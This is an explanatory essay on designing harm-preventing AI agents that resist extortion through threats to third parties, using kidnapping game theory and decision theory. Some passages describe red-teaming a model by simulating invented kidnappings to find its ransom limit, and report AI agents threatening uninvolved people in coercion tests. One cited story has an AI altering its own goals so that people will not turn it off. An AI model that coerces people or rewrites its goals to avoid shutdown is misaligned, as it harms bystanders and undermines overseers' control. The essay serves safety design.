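# Designing harm-preventing AI agents that cannot be extorted by threats to third parties

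## How a duty to prevent harm can be used against an agent

Extortion means using a threat to get something from someone. In the simplest case, the person who receives the threat is also the one who would suffer, as when a robber points a gun at a passer-by. In a kidnapping for ransom, the kidnapper threatens the hostage but sends the demand to a family, a company or a government. This is a third-party threat, meaning that the victim is neither the threatener nor the party that must decide whether to give in. Such a threat can influence anyone who cares what happens to the victim.

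People who design AI systems generally want an AI agent, meaning a system that acts on its own towards a goal, to care about harm to other people. A harm-preventing agent in the full sense treats harm to others as something to reduce, whoever causes it. Anyone who can put a person in danger and tell the agent what would end the danger therefore has a way to steer the agent.

### The relief fund and the kidnapper

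Suppose an AI agent controls the money of a relief organisation, and its operators have told it to minimise deaths. A kidnapper seizes an aid worker and demands a ransom from the agent. Let L be the harm of the hostage's death, set at 10. Let D be the harm of meeting the demand, set at 1 because the ransom would otherwise have bought food and medicine that prevent, on average, a tenth of a death. The agent estimates that the kidnapper will kill the hostage with probability q = 0.5 if it refuses and r = 0.1 if it pays, since kidnappers sometimes kill even after payment.

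- Refusing costs qL = 0.5 × 10 = 5.
- Paying costs D + rL = 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.

An agent that considers only the present case pays, because it accepts 0.2 expected deaths to avoid 0.5. The arithmetic is correct, and if this were the only kidnapping that could ever happen and nobody could learn of the payment, an agent with those instructions ought to pay.

The kidnapper can use the same figures to work out how much to ask for. The agent pays whenever D is less than (q − r)L, which is 4 here, so a kidnapper who asks for 1 could have asked for more. In return, he offers to lower the probability of harm from q to r. The economist Thomas Schelling stressed in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a threat needs a matching assurance that compliance will avert the harm. If the kidnapper killed as often after payment as after refusal, no ransom would be worth paying.

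This calculation leaves out the later effects of paying. The kidnapper now has money for another kidnapping and knows that the fund pays, and other people may find out too. Paying ransoms therefore attracts more kidnappers. Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats this as the strongest side effect of giving in, and says the true cost of a $10,000 ransom may be far more than $10,000. Paying promptly for vaccines also attracts more sellers, but the fund benefits from having more sellers of vaccines.

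A careful agent could add a penalty for this encouragement, but a fixed penalty gives weak protection. Suppose the agent adds 6 to the expected loss from any payment. With one hostage, the expected loss is now 8 for paying and 5 for refusing, so the agent refuses. If a kidnapper takes two hostages and asks for the same ransom, L doubles to 20. The expected loss is then 10 for refusing and 1 + 6 + 2 = 9 for paying, so the agent pays again. The penalty would have to grow with the size of the threat, and how large it should be depends on how much payment actually increases the number of kidnappings.

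### Why the agent has to care

Suppose an agent with the same fund mainly guards the bank balance and gives the hostage's life only a fraction w of its full weight. It pays when D is less than w(q − r)L, which here means when w is above 0.25. An accounting program with w = 0 never pays, so a kidnapper who knows this has no reason to approach it.

Schelling distinguished taking something by force from making someone hand it over. Force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but hurting achieves something only if the victim has something to lose and the threatener knows what it is. In Schelling's example, a threat to ram another car fails if nobody is in it. He describes hostages as representing the power to hurt "in its purest form" and gives the example of Genghis Khan, who drove captive women, children and old men ahead of his army so that they would be the first to die if a town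 resisted.

Once operators tell an AI agent to minimise deaths, an extorter can pressure it by threatening anyone's life, even though the agent has no family and may be indifferent to being switched off. An agent indifferent to deaths could not be extorted this way, but it would be no use for relief work.

Killing the hostage brings a kidnapper no money and adds a murder to his crimes. Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, models such threats as a game in which the victim either resists or complies and the threatener either accepts the result or punishes. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the threat is inherently implausible. Ellsberg listed four ways to overcome this problem. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what a rational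 person would do in the threatener's position, or seem irrational or actually be so.

All four work by raising the victim's estimate of q, which does not have to be very high. With the other numbers unchanged, the relief agent pays as soon as it puts q above 0.2. It pays when q − r is greater than D/L, so the more the agent values life, the less convincing the threat has to be.

### Threats, warnings, offers and floods

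An agent that refused every request of the form "pay, or someone may die" would be useless, because most of a relief fund's work is answering such requests. The four situations below have the same costs as the kidnapping but differ in their baseline, which is what would have happened without the demand.

| Situation | Cost of not paying | Cost of paying | Baseline | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kidnapper demands 1 for a hostage | 5 | 2 | 0 | Threat |
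| A doctor charges 1 to treat a sick aid worker | 5 | 2 | 5 | Offer |
| An informant reports that bandits plan to attack an aid worker on the road; a safer route costs 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | Warning |
| A river may flood an aid worker's house; a barrier costs 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | Natural danger |

The same words can express a threat or an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or a drug company. The entry distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline, which is what would normally happen. A passer-by who keeps her wallet normally comes to no harm, so the robber's proposal makes her worse off than normal and is a threat. A customer who declines to buy a holiday normally gets no holiday, so the salesman's proposal leaves her no worse off than normal and is an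 offer.

Scott Anderson's *On the Immorality of Threatening* describes a warning as a report of a situation that exists anyway, whereas a threat creates the situation. The informant in the table has therefore helped the fund, even though the news puts as much pressure on it as a ransom note would. A person can also warn about his own conduct. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) says that a householder who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If the householder says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would prefer not to. This gives a working definition of a threat as an announcement that one will cause harm unless a demand is met, where causing the harm would otherwise bring the threatener no gain.

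The distinction matters to the relief agent because a reputation for refusing can influence the kidnapper but not the river. The kidnapper took a hostage because he expected payment, and he would have less reason to do so if the fund were known to refuse. The river will rise or not whatever policy the fund adopts, so refusing to build barriers would only let people drown.

The baselines in the table can be hard to identify in real cases. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion, which shaped most later work, describes the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", then gives a case in which those words can point to different baselines. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if "expected" means what one would predict, since the slave is no worse off than usual, but a threat if it means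 what people may rightly expect of each other. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. On Alan Wertheimer's later account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a proposal is a threat if the proposer will leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, often by violating a right. The threat coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice except to give in.

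A relief fund could face Nozick's case in practice. A militia that kills villagers every week proposes to stop for a month in return for money. On a predictive baseline this is an offer, and the fund should treat it much as it treats the river. But if the fund becomes known for reasoning this way, other armed groups will have a reason to start killing so that they can sell a pause later. If the purpose of refusing is to discourage threats, the baseline has to be what the militia would have done had it never expected anyone to pay. An agent reading a message from a stranger will often be unable to determine this, because it depends on the stranger's motives.

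Baumann has the same problem with the "default option", which he tentatively defines as what each side would do if it simply pursued its own interests. By that definition, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion of anyone who would rather not help. He suspects that people condemn extortion but accept such laws because the average person loses from extortion and gains from the laws.

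### What makes extortion feasible

Baumann's account helps identify which parts of the kidnapper's position an agent or its developer could change. In his example, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. He argues that extortion works best under three conditions, all of which Alice meets: the threatener can gain much and lose little, the target saves little by refusing compared with what it risks, and carrying out the threat hurts the target far more than the threatener.

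Retaliation makes a threat more expensive to carry out. Suppose Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat now costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500, and costs Bob $11,000 instead of $10,000. His loss falls from 20 times hers to 4.4 times. A harm-preventing agent would find it hard to retaliate, because it also counts hurting the kidnapper, or the people around him, as harm. In the relief fund's case, retaliation would mean involving the police.

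Whether to give in to a threat also depends on who is watching. Baumann considers terrorists who demand $1 million for the release of an American journalist. The US government may do better to refuse even if it values her life at much more than that, since other groups are watching and the money would strengthen the captors. He bases this on the circumstances rather than on principle, so a government with fewer observers and less prestige at stake might reasonably pay. Making threats is pointless in a population where almost everyone refuses and people are quick to punish extortionists.

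Better prediction and commitment also do not obviously favour either side. If each side could predict the other perfectly, the kidnapper might foresee a refusal and not take a hostage. Baumann considers it just as plausible that the target would foresee that the kidnapper has committed himself to killing the hostage if he is not paid, and would therefore pay.

### When the target is an AI system

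AI agents already receive third-party threats, at least from other AI agents. In the coercion tests of *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), three of the attacking models threatened a named third party in 61 to 87 percent of transcripts. One told its target that any delay would bring a disciplinary report against the product lead, a man who was not taking part in the exchange. (Tests in which the AI model itself may threaten or blackmail people, as in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) and *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), concern a different problem.)

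An AI target differs from a human official mostly in how much a threatener can find out about it. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that one can run many copies of an AI, erase its memory and inspect its source code, none of which can be done to a person. When a relief official pays a ransom, kidnappers learn something about that official, but when an AI agent pays, they learn something about every copy of the same model, including copies that manage other funds in other countries. One copy's payment therefore puts the aid workers of all the other copies at risk.

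The kidnapper may not need a first payment to find the agent's limit. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and so learn what it will do in the real game. Someone with access to the model behind the relief agent could describe an invented kidnapping, raise the ransom a little at a time, and find the limit of 4 before taking a hostage. The model would have no memory of the earlier attempts. If the simulation is close enough to the model's normal surroundings, the model may be unable to distinguish the two.

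Whether a model refuses or pays in a rehearsal can therefore determine whether a real kidnapping takes place. If the model refuses in every trial, the kidnapper has good reason to look elsewhere. A human official would find it harder to deter the kidnapper this way, because a public vow never to pay might be bluster. A model that refuses in most trials but gives in to a particular wording is in a worse position, because a patient kidnapper will find that wording.

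Developers can act before anyone makes a threat. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argues that obstinacy helps only before the threatener has committed himself. It describes everyday arrangements that take the decision away from the person someone might threaten. Bank vaults have time locks, some trucks carried signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm, and Yale did not let instructors change a recorded grade, which protected them from students. Developers can limit a model's behaviour in a similar way, and some already set a few limits in advance. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, leaves most decisions to judgement but holds that there are some things Claude should never do.

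Fixing the policy in advance may not end the negotiation, because the threatener can turn to whoever is able to change the policy. In Schelling's example, a house buyer makes a binding bet that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the person who holds the bet a small sum to cancel it. A kidnapper who finds that the relief agent cannot pay may likewise write to the people who can change its instructions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the related point that AI commitments in general may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. This is awkward for safety, because developers have strong reasons to keep humans able to step in and correct an AI system. The paper also warns that the means of making credible commitments may be used to make credible threats.

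### An agent that changes its own goals

If the developer does nothing, a capable enough agent might notice the weakness and deal with it on its own. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that it would have reason to do so. They use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean an AI that could come to match or surpass human intelligence. An AGI's utility function is the complete specification of what it cares about. The orthogonality thesis, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

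An agent normally has reason to keep its goals. An AI that wants paperclips will not switch to wanting thumbtacks, because it judges the switch by how many paperclips would result. Miller and colleagues look for exceptions and expect most of them to meet three conditions: the agent expects that adopting new goals will serve its old ones better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can see its goals at least in part, since otherwise the change would not affect what they do.

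Blackmail fits all three. In the story that opens the paper, an AI built to make paperclips first gives weight to its programmers' wishes and then to the flourishing of humanity, so that people will trust it and not turn it off. It then notices that a group that could credibly threaten to kill many people could now force it into changes it would regard as losses. So it gives itself an enormous dislike of giving in to blackmail, and makes the change in a way that convinces potential blackmailers. In the relief fund's terms, the agent adds a penalty P to the cost of paying. Paying now costs 2 + P and refusing still costs 5, so any P above 3 makes it refuse this kidnapper. Larger threats need a larger P, which is why the penalty in the story is enormous.

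The paper recommends the same remedy for Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the demand. It mentions that a probability of one in a trillion might be enough to make an AI pay. The relief agent's rule, pay when q − r exceeds D/L, has this weakness because a threatener who can describe a large enough L needs almost no credibility.

Judged by the agent's original goal, the change is beneficial only if blackmailers believe it has happened. Each kidnapping led to a harm of 2 under the old goals and leads to a harm of 5 under the new ones, so the change reduces harm only if it prevents more than three in five kidnappings. Blackmailers may be hard to convince because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the agent would do even better by pretending to have changed. Other parties know this and will look for evidence that is hard to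 fake.

It is also hard to specify what the agent should dislike. For example, two players might have to agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, and one might refuse to accept less than $80. The authors write that this looks close to blackmail, but that it is unclear how it differs from a player reasonably holding out for $50, or a barista refusing to hand over a latte for less than $3.95. An agent that drew the line badly might refuse to pay the doctor in the table above, or lose the ability to buy off an enemy when that was sensible.

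The argument assumes an agent that can edit its goals and show them to others, and whether it holds depends on the agent's environment. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no need to change its goals. Where the argument applies, it gives an AI reason to resist threats, but also to make itself a more convincing blackmailer or to become the player who insists on $80. A developer who wants only the resistance to threats would have to build it in first and decide which demands count as threats.

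## Game-theory models of kidnapping and refusal

The relief fund's calculation treated the kidnapper's behaviour as fixed. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, the kidnapper chooses whether to kidnap and what ransom to demand based on how he expects the fund to respond. Most later work starts from two such models. Reinhard Selten modelled how a kidnapper sets his demand, and Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler modelled when a government should promise never to meet one.

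### Selten's kidnapping game

Selten, a German economist, published *A Simple Game Model of Kidnapping* in 1976. The players are a kidnapper and the hostage's family, and each knows what every outcome is worth to the other. Some symbols here differ from Selten's because the relief fund's calculation already uses D and q.

1. The kidnapper decides whether to kidnap anyone. If he does not, the game ends.
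2. He demands a sum A.
3. The family offers a sum C, which can be anything from nothing to A.
4. If C is less than A, the kidnapper may kill the hostage in anger. He does so with probability a(1 − C/A), where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. An offer of nothing leads to a killing with probability a, an offer of half the demand with probability a/2, and full payment with probability 0.
5. If he has not killed in anger, he chooses between releasing the hostage for C and killing the hostage anyway.
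6. The police catch him with probability k, whatever he did with the hostage.

| Outcome | Kidnapper | Family |
|---|---|---|
| No kidnapping | 0 | 0 |
| He releases the hostage and escapes | C | −C |
| He releases the hostage and the police catch him | −X | 0 |
| He kills the hostage and escapes | −Y | −W |
| He kills the hostage and the police catch him | −Z | −W |

X, Y, Z and W are all positive, and Z is at least as large as X because the courts punish murder more severely. The family loses nothing in the third row because Selten assumed the police would return the ransom.

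Selten solved the game backwards from the last decision. His solution allows only threats that a player would still want to carry out when the time came, a requirement called subgame perfection. The economics website Econlib gives the example of a firm that threatens a price war against any newcomer to its markets. The newcomer can see that a price war would cost the firm more than it was worth, so it ignores the threat and enters.

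The kidnapper's threat has the same weakness. At move 5, releasing the hostage is worth (1 − k)C − kX to him, and killing the hostage is worth −(1 − k)Y − kZ. Releasing is better even if C is zero, so a kidnapper who thinks only of his own gain never kills the hostage.

If a were zero, the family would offer nothing, because the kidnapper would release the hostage anyway to avoid a murder charge. Foreseeing this, he would not kidnap anyone. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) adapts Selten's game to ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and confirms that the criminal's best demand is zero when a is zero. But real kidnappers do collect ransoms, so Selten had to assume that the threat has some credibility that the kidnapper's interests do not explain. The number a represents this credibility.

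Ellsberg listed being or seeming irrational as one of four ways to make an implausible threat work, and it helps Selten's kidnapper in the same way. Cartwright and colleagues note that the threat's effect depends on how likely the victim thinks the killing is, so the kidnapper's anger need not be real. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, suggest another explanation, that the kidnapper lashes out because he believes the family could have paid and chose not to.

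### How much the kidnapper asks for

Suppose the family's loss if the hostage dies is W = 120, the kidnapper's temper is a = 0.5, and the police catch him with probability k = 0.2. The family chooses the offer that minimises its expected loss, and Selten's solution divides the possible ransom demands into three ranges.

- If A is at most aW/[(1 + a)(1 − k)], which is 50 here, the family pays in full.
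- If A is between 50 and 150, the family offers part of it, and the offer shrinks as the demand grows.
- If A is above aW/[(1 − a)(1 − k)], which is 150 here, the family offers nothing.

If the kidnapper asks for 100, the family's best offer is 25 and the hostage dies with probability 0.375. The kidnapper collects less than if he had asked for 50 and is more likely to kill the hostage. So he asks for 50, the family pays, and the hostage goes free. Allowing for the 0.2 chance of capture, he expects to keep 40. The kidnapping is worthwhile for him if 40 is more than his expected punishment, 0.2X, so X, his loss if captured, must be less than 200.

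If better policing raises k to 0.4, the demand rises from 50 to about 67, because the family is more likely to get its money back and will therefore pay more. Iqbal and colleagues conclude that extra policing is less effective than it looks. It still deters kidnapping, because the kidnapper's expected takings stay at 40 while his expected punishment doubles. Kidnapping is now worthwhile only if his loss from capture is less than 100.

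A kidnapper can get more by refusing to haggle. In the original example, a family that must pay in full or not at all would pay up to 75, because at that price its expected loss is 60 whether it pays (0.8 × 75) or refuses (0.5 × 120). The relief fund faced the same kind of choice when its limit was 4. Analyzing the problem from the kidnapper's side, Cartwright and colleagues recommend this tactic and add that he should also be reliable. He therefore does best with a reputation for being hard on families that refuse and keeping his word to those that pay. If the hostage had a 20 percent chance of dying even after full payment, the highest demand that a family able to haggle would meet in full would fall from 50 to 40.

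The family's means also limit the demand, so if it can raise only 30, the kidnapper asks for 30. Suppose he has a 20% chance of being caught, in which case he loses the ransom and receives a punishment as bad for him as losing 100. His expected punishment is then 20. If the family can raise less than 25, he expects to keep less than 20, so the kidnapping isn't worthwhile. An AI agent's developer could likewise give the agent a low spending limit that it cannot change. The limit would deter only kidnappers who knew about it and believed that nobody else would pay the rest.

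### When the police try harder to catch killers

Selten assumed that killing the hostage does not affect the chance of capture. Iqbal and colleagues drop this assumption. In their version the police catch the kidnapper with probability k₀ if he released the hostage and k₁ if he killed the hostage. They also let the family's loss from a killing differ, at W₁ if the killer escapes and W₂ if the police catch him. The kidnapper's best demand becomes

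A = a/(1 + a) × [(1 − k₁)W₁ + k₁W₂]/(1 − k₀).

If the police try harder to catch killers (k₁ > k₀), releasing the hostage remains the kidnapper's best choice at move 5. If k₀ > k₁, perhaps because a freed hostage can identify him, killing may be better for him. A kidnapper who foresaw this would not have started, because killing always leaves him worse off than not kidnapping anyone, but one who realises it only after he has a hostage may kill.

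Iqbal and colleagues advise putting extra police resources into k₁, because this lowers the ransom as well as discouraging kidnapping. (They write in one sentence that the ransom rises, but their formula and discussion both indicate that it falls if W₁ is larger than W₂.) The effect can be small. For example, if W₁ is 120, W₂ is 90 and k₀ is 0.2, raising k₁ from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the demand from 47.5 to 42.5. The demand falls only because the family finds some comfort in seeing a killer caught. If W₁ and W₂ were equal, raising k₁ would not change it.

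In this example, k₀ matters more than k₁ for discouraging kidnappers. If the kidnapper loses 100 when captured after a release, raising k₀ by ten percentage points lowers his expected gain by 10, while raising k₁ by ten points lowers it by 1. But k₁ may matter more than the model implies, because the model treats a as fixed. A kidnapper who knew that the police would hunt him down for a killing might control his temper better.

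### When a promise to refuse deters

In Selten's model, the family decides after hearing the demand and cannot announce in advance that it will not pay. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, gave the target an earlier move and asked when a government would want to commit to never negotiating with hostage-takers.

In their game, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which determines how likely an attempt to take hostages is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to try. If they succeed, the government either concedes or refuses. The argument for a no-concessions policy is that terrorists won't take hostages if they expect to gain nothing from it. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe this policy as one of the pillars of US policy against terrorism.

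An example with invented numbers shows what the policy needs. An attempt to take hostages succeeds with probability 0.8. The terrorists gain 50 if the government concedes, lose 10 if it refuses, and lose 20 if the attempt fails. If they think the government will concede with probability p, their expected gain from an attempt is

0.8 × [50p − 10(1 − p)] − 0.2 × 20 = 48p − 12.

They attack if they put the chance of a concession, p, above 0.25. Below that, the promise deters them even if they have some doubts about it.

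**The terrorists must believe the promise.** Sandler and Arce cite a 1983 model in which terrorists use the government's past concessions to estimate what they will get. In that model, every concession that becomes public raises p. During the Iran-Contra affair of 1985–86, the Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three American hostages, Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen, while its official policy was to refuse such deals. A terrorist who knew of that trade had good reason to put p above zero despite the official policy.

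**Refusal must leave the terrorists with nothing.** Suppose a refused demand brings the terrorists publicity worth 10 instead of costing them 10. Their expected gain becomes 32p + 4, which is positive even if p is zero, so they attack a government that they are certain will refuse. Sandler and Arce give publicity and martyrdom as reasons why a fanatical group might do this, and a group that values martyrdom may gain even from a failed attempt. In the publicity example, only better security would deter them, by bringing the chance of a successful attempt below two in three.

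Laster's *Calculating Terror* (2013) separates hostage-takers into kidnappers, who act only if they expect payment, and killers, who always take hostages and kill them even if the government pays. A promise to refuse can influence kidnappers but not killers, and a target usually has to decide without knowing which it faces. On its original figures, the relief fund should pay in a single case unless it thinks there is more than a three-in-four chance that the hostage-taker is a killer.

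**A policy of refusal requires that no hostage be so valuable that the government breaks its promise.** Refusing may be the best policy to announce, but conceding may be better once terrorists hold a particular hostage. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because whoever made it will later want to abandon it. Israel had a policy of refusing, but when terrorists seized schoolchildren at Maalot in May 1974, it was prepared to exchange prisoners for them. Sandler and Arce point out that a government cannot know in advance whom terrorists will take, so it cannot know how much it will lose by keeping its promise.

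The relief fund's fixed penalty of 6 has the same weakness. A second hostage was enough to overcome it, and a single hostage with L above 17.5 would be too. A promise that fails when the stakes are high enough may therefore only change whom kidnappers choose.

Sandler and Arce write that a government would have to lose its freedom to decide, perhaps through a constitutional amendment or a costly punishment for conceding, and would have to spend enough on security to stop attempts from succeeding. They regard all these conditions as doubtful in practice. Lapan and Sandler considered a version with several rounds, in which conceding damages a government's reputation, making refusal more attractive, but Laster notes that they did not analyse it in detail.

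Refusal works less well in other models. *To Negotiate or Not to Negotiate, That is the Question* models a government and a single group that wants political change and may turn to violence. In this model, a strict policy of not negotiating never leaves the government better off. Refusing seems more useful against ransom kidnappers, who can choose another target or another line of work.

### The break-even ratio

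Even when everyone believes the fund's promise to refuse ransom demands, the promise is worth making only if it prevents enough kidnappings to make up for the hostages who die when the fund refuses.

Suppose the relief fund receives m₁ threats a year if it has a reputation for paying and m₀ if it has a reputation for refusing. Each threat causes a harm of D + rL if the fund pays and qL if it refuses. Refusing does less harm in total when m₀qL is less than m₁(D + rL), or

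m₁/m₀ > qL/(D + rL).

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, which is 5/2 = 2.5 with the original figures. If the fund would face 10 kidnappings a year when it refuses to pay, the annual harm is 50. If it pays, 25 kidnappings cause the same harm, so refusing is better only if paying would attract more than 25 a year.

The number of extra kidnappings that payment causes has to be estimated from data. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. Read as a ratio, that is about 1.6 to 1.9, which is too low to justify refusal with the fund's original figures. Small changes in those figures can reverse this result, as the table shows for L = 10.

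| Change from the original figures | Harm if the fund refuses | Harm if it pays | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (q = 0.5, r = 0.1, D = 1) | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Kidnappers rarely carry out the threat (q = 0.25) | 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| They nearly always do (q = 0.9) | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| They always release a hostage after payment (r = 0) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| They often kill after payment (r = 0.3) | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
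| The ransom does little harm (D = 0.1) | 5 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| The ransom does more harm (D = 3) | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| The ransom reaches the fund's limit (D = 4) | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Refusal is hardest to justify when the kidnapper demands little, reliably releases the hostage if paid, and harms the hostage if refused. If D is 0.1 and r is zero, the ratio is 50. This is a problem for designers of harm-preventing agents, because an extorter might deliberately ask for very little.

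He would be giving up money, though. A kidnapper who knows the fund's limit and wants as much as possible asks for just under 4, which makes the ratio barely above 1. The fund then loses almost as much by paying as by refusing, so refusing is the better policy if it prevents even a few kidnappings. Selten's game gives a similar result. At the kidnapper's best demand of 50, the family loses 40 on average by paying and 60 by offering nothing, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio in that game is always 1 + a, so it stays below 2. The relief fund's ratio was 2.5 only because the kidnapper asked for much less than he could have got.

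D should include any violence that the ransom pays for, except further kidnappings of the fund's own staff, which m₁ already counts. The formula also assumes that the same kinds of people threaten payers and refusers. A killer in Laster's sense will cause a harm of 10 if the fund refuses and 11 if it pays, so the fund loses nothing by refusing him. A hostage-taker who wants publicity but would release the hostage for money is a bigger problem, because the promise to refuse does not keep him away, and if the fund refuses, a hostage it could have saved dies.

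Switching from paying to refusing also takes time to reduce kidnappings, since kidnappers have to notice the change. Suppose the fund faces 20 kidnappings a year as a payer and would eventually face 5 as a refuser, a ratio of 4, which is well above 2.5. Each year that kidnappers don't yet believe the new policy, the fund suffers an extra harm of 20 × (5 − 2) = 60. Once they believe it, the annual harm falls from 40 to 25, so each year of disbelief takes four years to make up. If the fund gives in during the first year, it will have suffered much of this extra harm without any benefit.

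An agent could also pay only some of the time, rather than always paying or always refusing. This idea belongs to decision theory.

### The free-rider problem

The discussion so far has assumed that kidnappers judge the fund by its own reputation. But a kidnapper may know only that his hostage works for some relief organisation, and that relief organisations often pay ransoms. One fund's refusal then discourages him only slightly, and all relief organisations share the benefit.

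Suppose kidnappers cannot tell ten funds apart. If all ten pay, each suffers 12 kidnappings in a decade, and each fund that switches to refusing reduces the number of kidnappings at every fund by 1. As before, a kidnapping causes a harm of 2 at a fund that pays and 5 at one that refuses.

| Funds that refuse | Kidnappings at each fund | Harm at each payer | Harm at each refuser | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
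| 0 | 12 | 24 | – | 240 |
| 1 | 11 | 22 | 55 | 253 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 45 | 261 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 30 | 228 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 141 |
| 10 | 2 | – | 10 | 100 |

All ten funds are better off if everyone refuses than if everyone pays. But whatever the others do, each fund reduces the harm to its own hostages by paying. The first fund to refuse raises its own harm from 24 to 55 and lowers each of the others' by 2. When the other nine refuse, the tenth can reduce its own harm from 10 to 6 by paying. It then free-rides on a deterrent that the others accept more harm to maintain.

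A few refusers can also increase total harm. In this example, total harm rises until three funds refuse and falls below its starting level only when six do. Even a fund that cared equally about everyone's hostages would have no reason to refuse first unless it expected several others to follow.

Criminals who cannot tell their victims apart will attack even those who refuse to pay, and these refusers suffer because other victims' payments make the business profitable. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) shows that such criminals make the most profit by charging everyone the same price, one high enough that many victims will not pay. If the number of payers falls linearly as the price rises, fewer than half of victims would pay at the most profitable price.

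Cartwright and colleagues explain why governments have less trouble with this than private victims do. In Lapan and Sandler's model, the same government faces every hostage-taker, so it gets the whole benefit of its own firmness, while separate firms or families do not. Governments still have the problem among themselves. In *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, Sandler (2003) argues that terrorist networks exploit governments' failure to coordinate.

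Sandler and Arce model the decision to attack a terrorist group that threatens both the United States and the European Union. Action by either gives each of them a benefit of 4 and costs the one that acts 6. Either would lose 2 by acting alone, so neither acts, although each would gain 2 if both did. If the United States is the terrorists' favourite target and gains 8 from its own action, it will act alone and Europe will free-ride. Similarly, the organisation threatened most often could have the best reason to refuse ransoms by itself. Sandler and Arce also describe countries that let a terrorist group operate freely as long as it leaves them alone, which undoes the work of countries that resist. A relief fund that paid a militia regular protection money would do something similar.

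If kidnappers can identify the refusers, refusing makes a target safer, but some of the kidnappers may move on to its neighbours. Sandler and Arce describe a comparable race in security spending, in which each country tries to push attacks abroad. Suppose each kidnapping causes 2 units of harm if the fund pays and 5 if it refuses. One fund's refusal reduces its own kidnappings from 10 to 2, but six of the missing eight happen at funds that pay. The refuser's ratio of kidnappings before and after is 5, twice the 2.5 it needs to break even. Yet total harm rises from 20 to 22, because its two remaining kidnappings cause 10 units of harm and the six at other funds cause 12. An agent that counts harm to everyone has to use the number of kidnappings across all targets, which it will usually know much less about than its own.

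A developer whose AI model runs many of the funds is closer to a government's position. It can change all their policies at once, and kidnappers who recognise the model will know what to expect. If they cannot tell which funds use it, whether refusal reduces harm depends on the share of funds the developer controls. In the example of ten identical funds, a developer that cared only about hostages taken from its own funds would need to control at least eight for switching them all to refusal to reduce the harm. If it cared about everyone's hostages, six would be enough.

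## Decision theory and the case for refusing threats

Suppose the relief fund has concluded that refusing ransoms prevents enough kidnappings to be worthwhile, and has announced that it will refuse. A kidnapper takes an aid worker anyway. The policy has failed to prevent this kidnapping, and the fund faces the same loss of 5 from refusing or 2 from paying. Whether its agent should still refuse is a question for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants.

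### Why an agent pays once the threat has arrived

Under causal decision theory, the standard theory in academic philosophy, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. It treats whatever the act cannot influence as fixed, including the hostage's capture, which has already happened. The agent still considers its reputation, because later kidnappings are among the effects of paying. It refuses if this payment would lead to two more kidnappings that cost the fund 2 each, bringing the total cost of paying to 6, but it pays if nobody else will ever hear of the payment.

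*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a case called mechanical blackmail, in which reputation plays no role. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her target. She writes a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She does not want to incriminate herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

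A causal agent that receives her letter pays, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer thought it safe to start the program because she foresaw this. She would have left the agent alone if it were one that refuses. The causal agent can follow this reasoning too, and before the blackmailer makes her prediction it would pay for a way to bind itself to refuse, but after the letter arrives, the same theory and goals lead it to pay her.

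*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a case in which a researcher threatens an AI that trades shares. The researcher has the AI's source code and can release a virus that will cost the AI and the researcher $150 million each unless the AI sends $100 million. A programmer who reasoned causally would build an AI that refuses to pay, but an AI that itself reasons causally pays.

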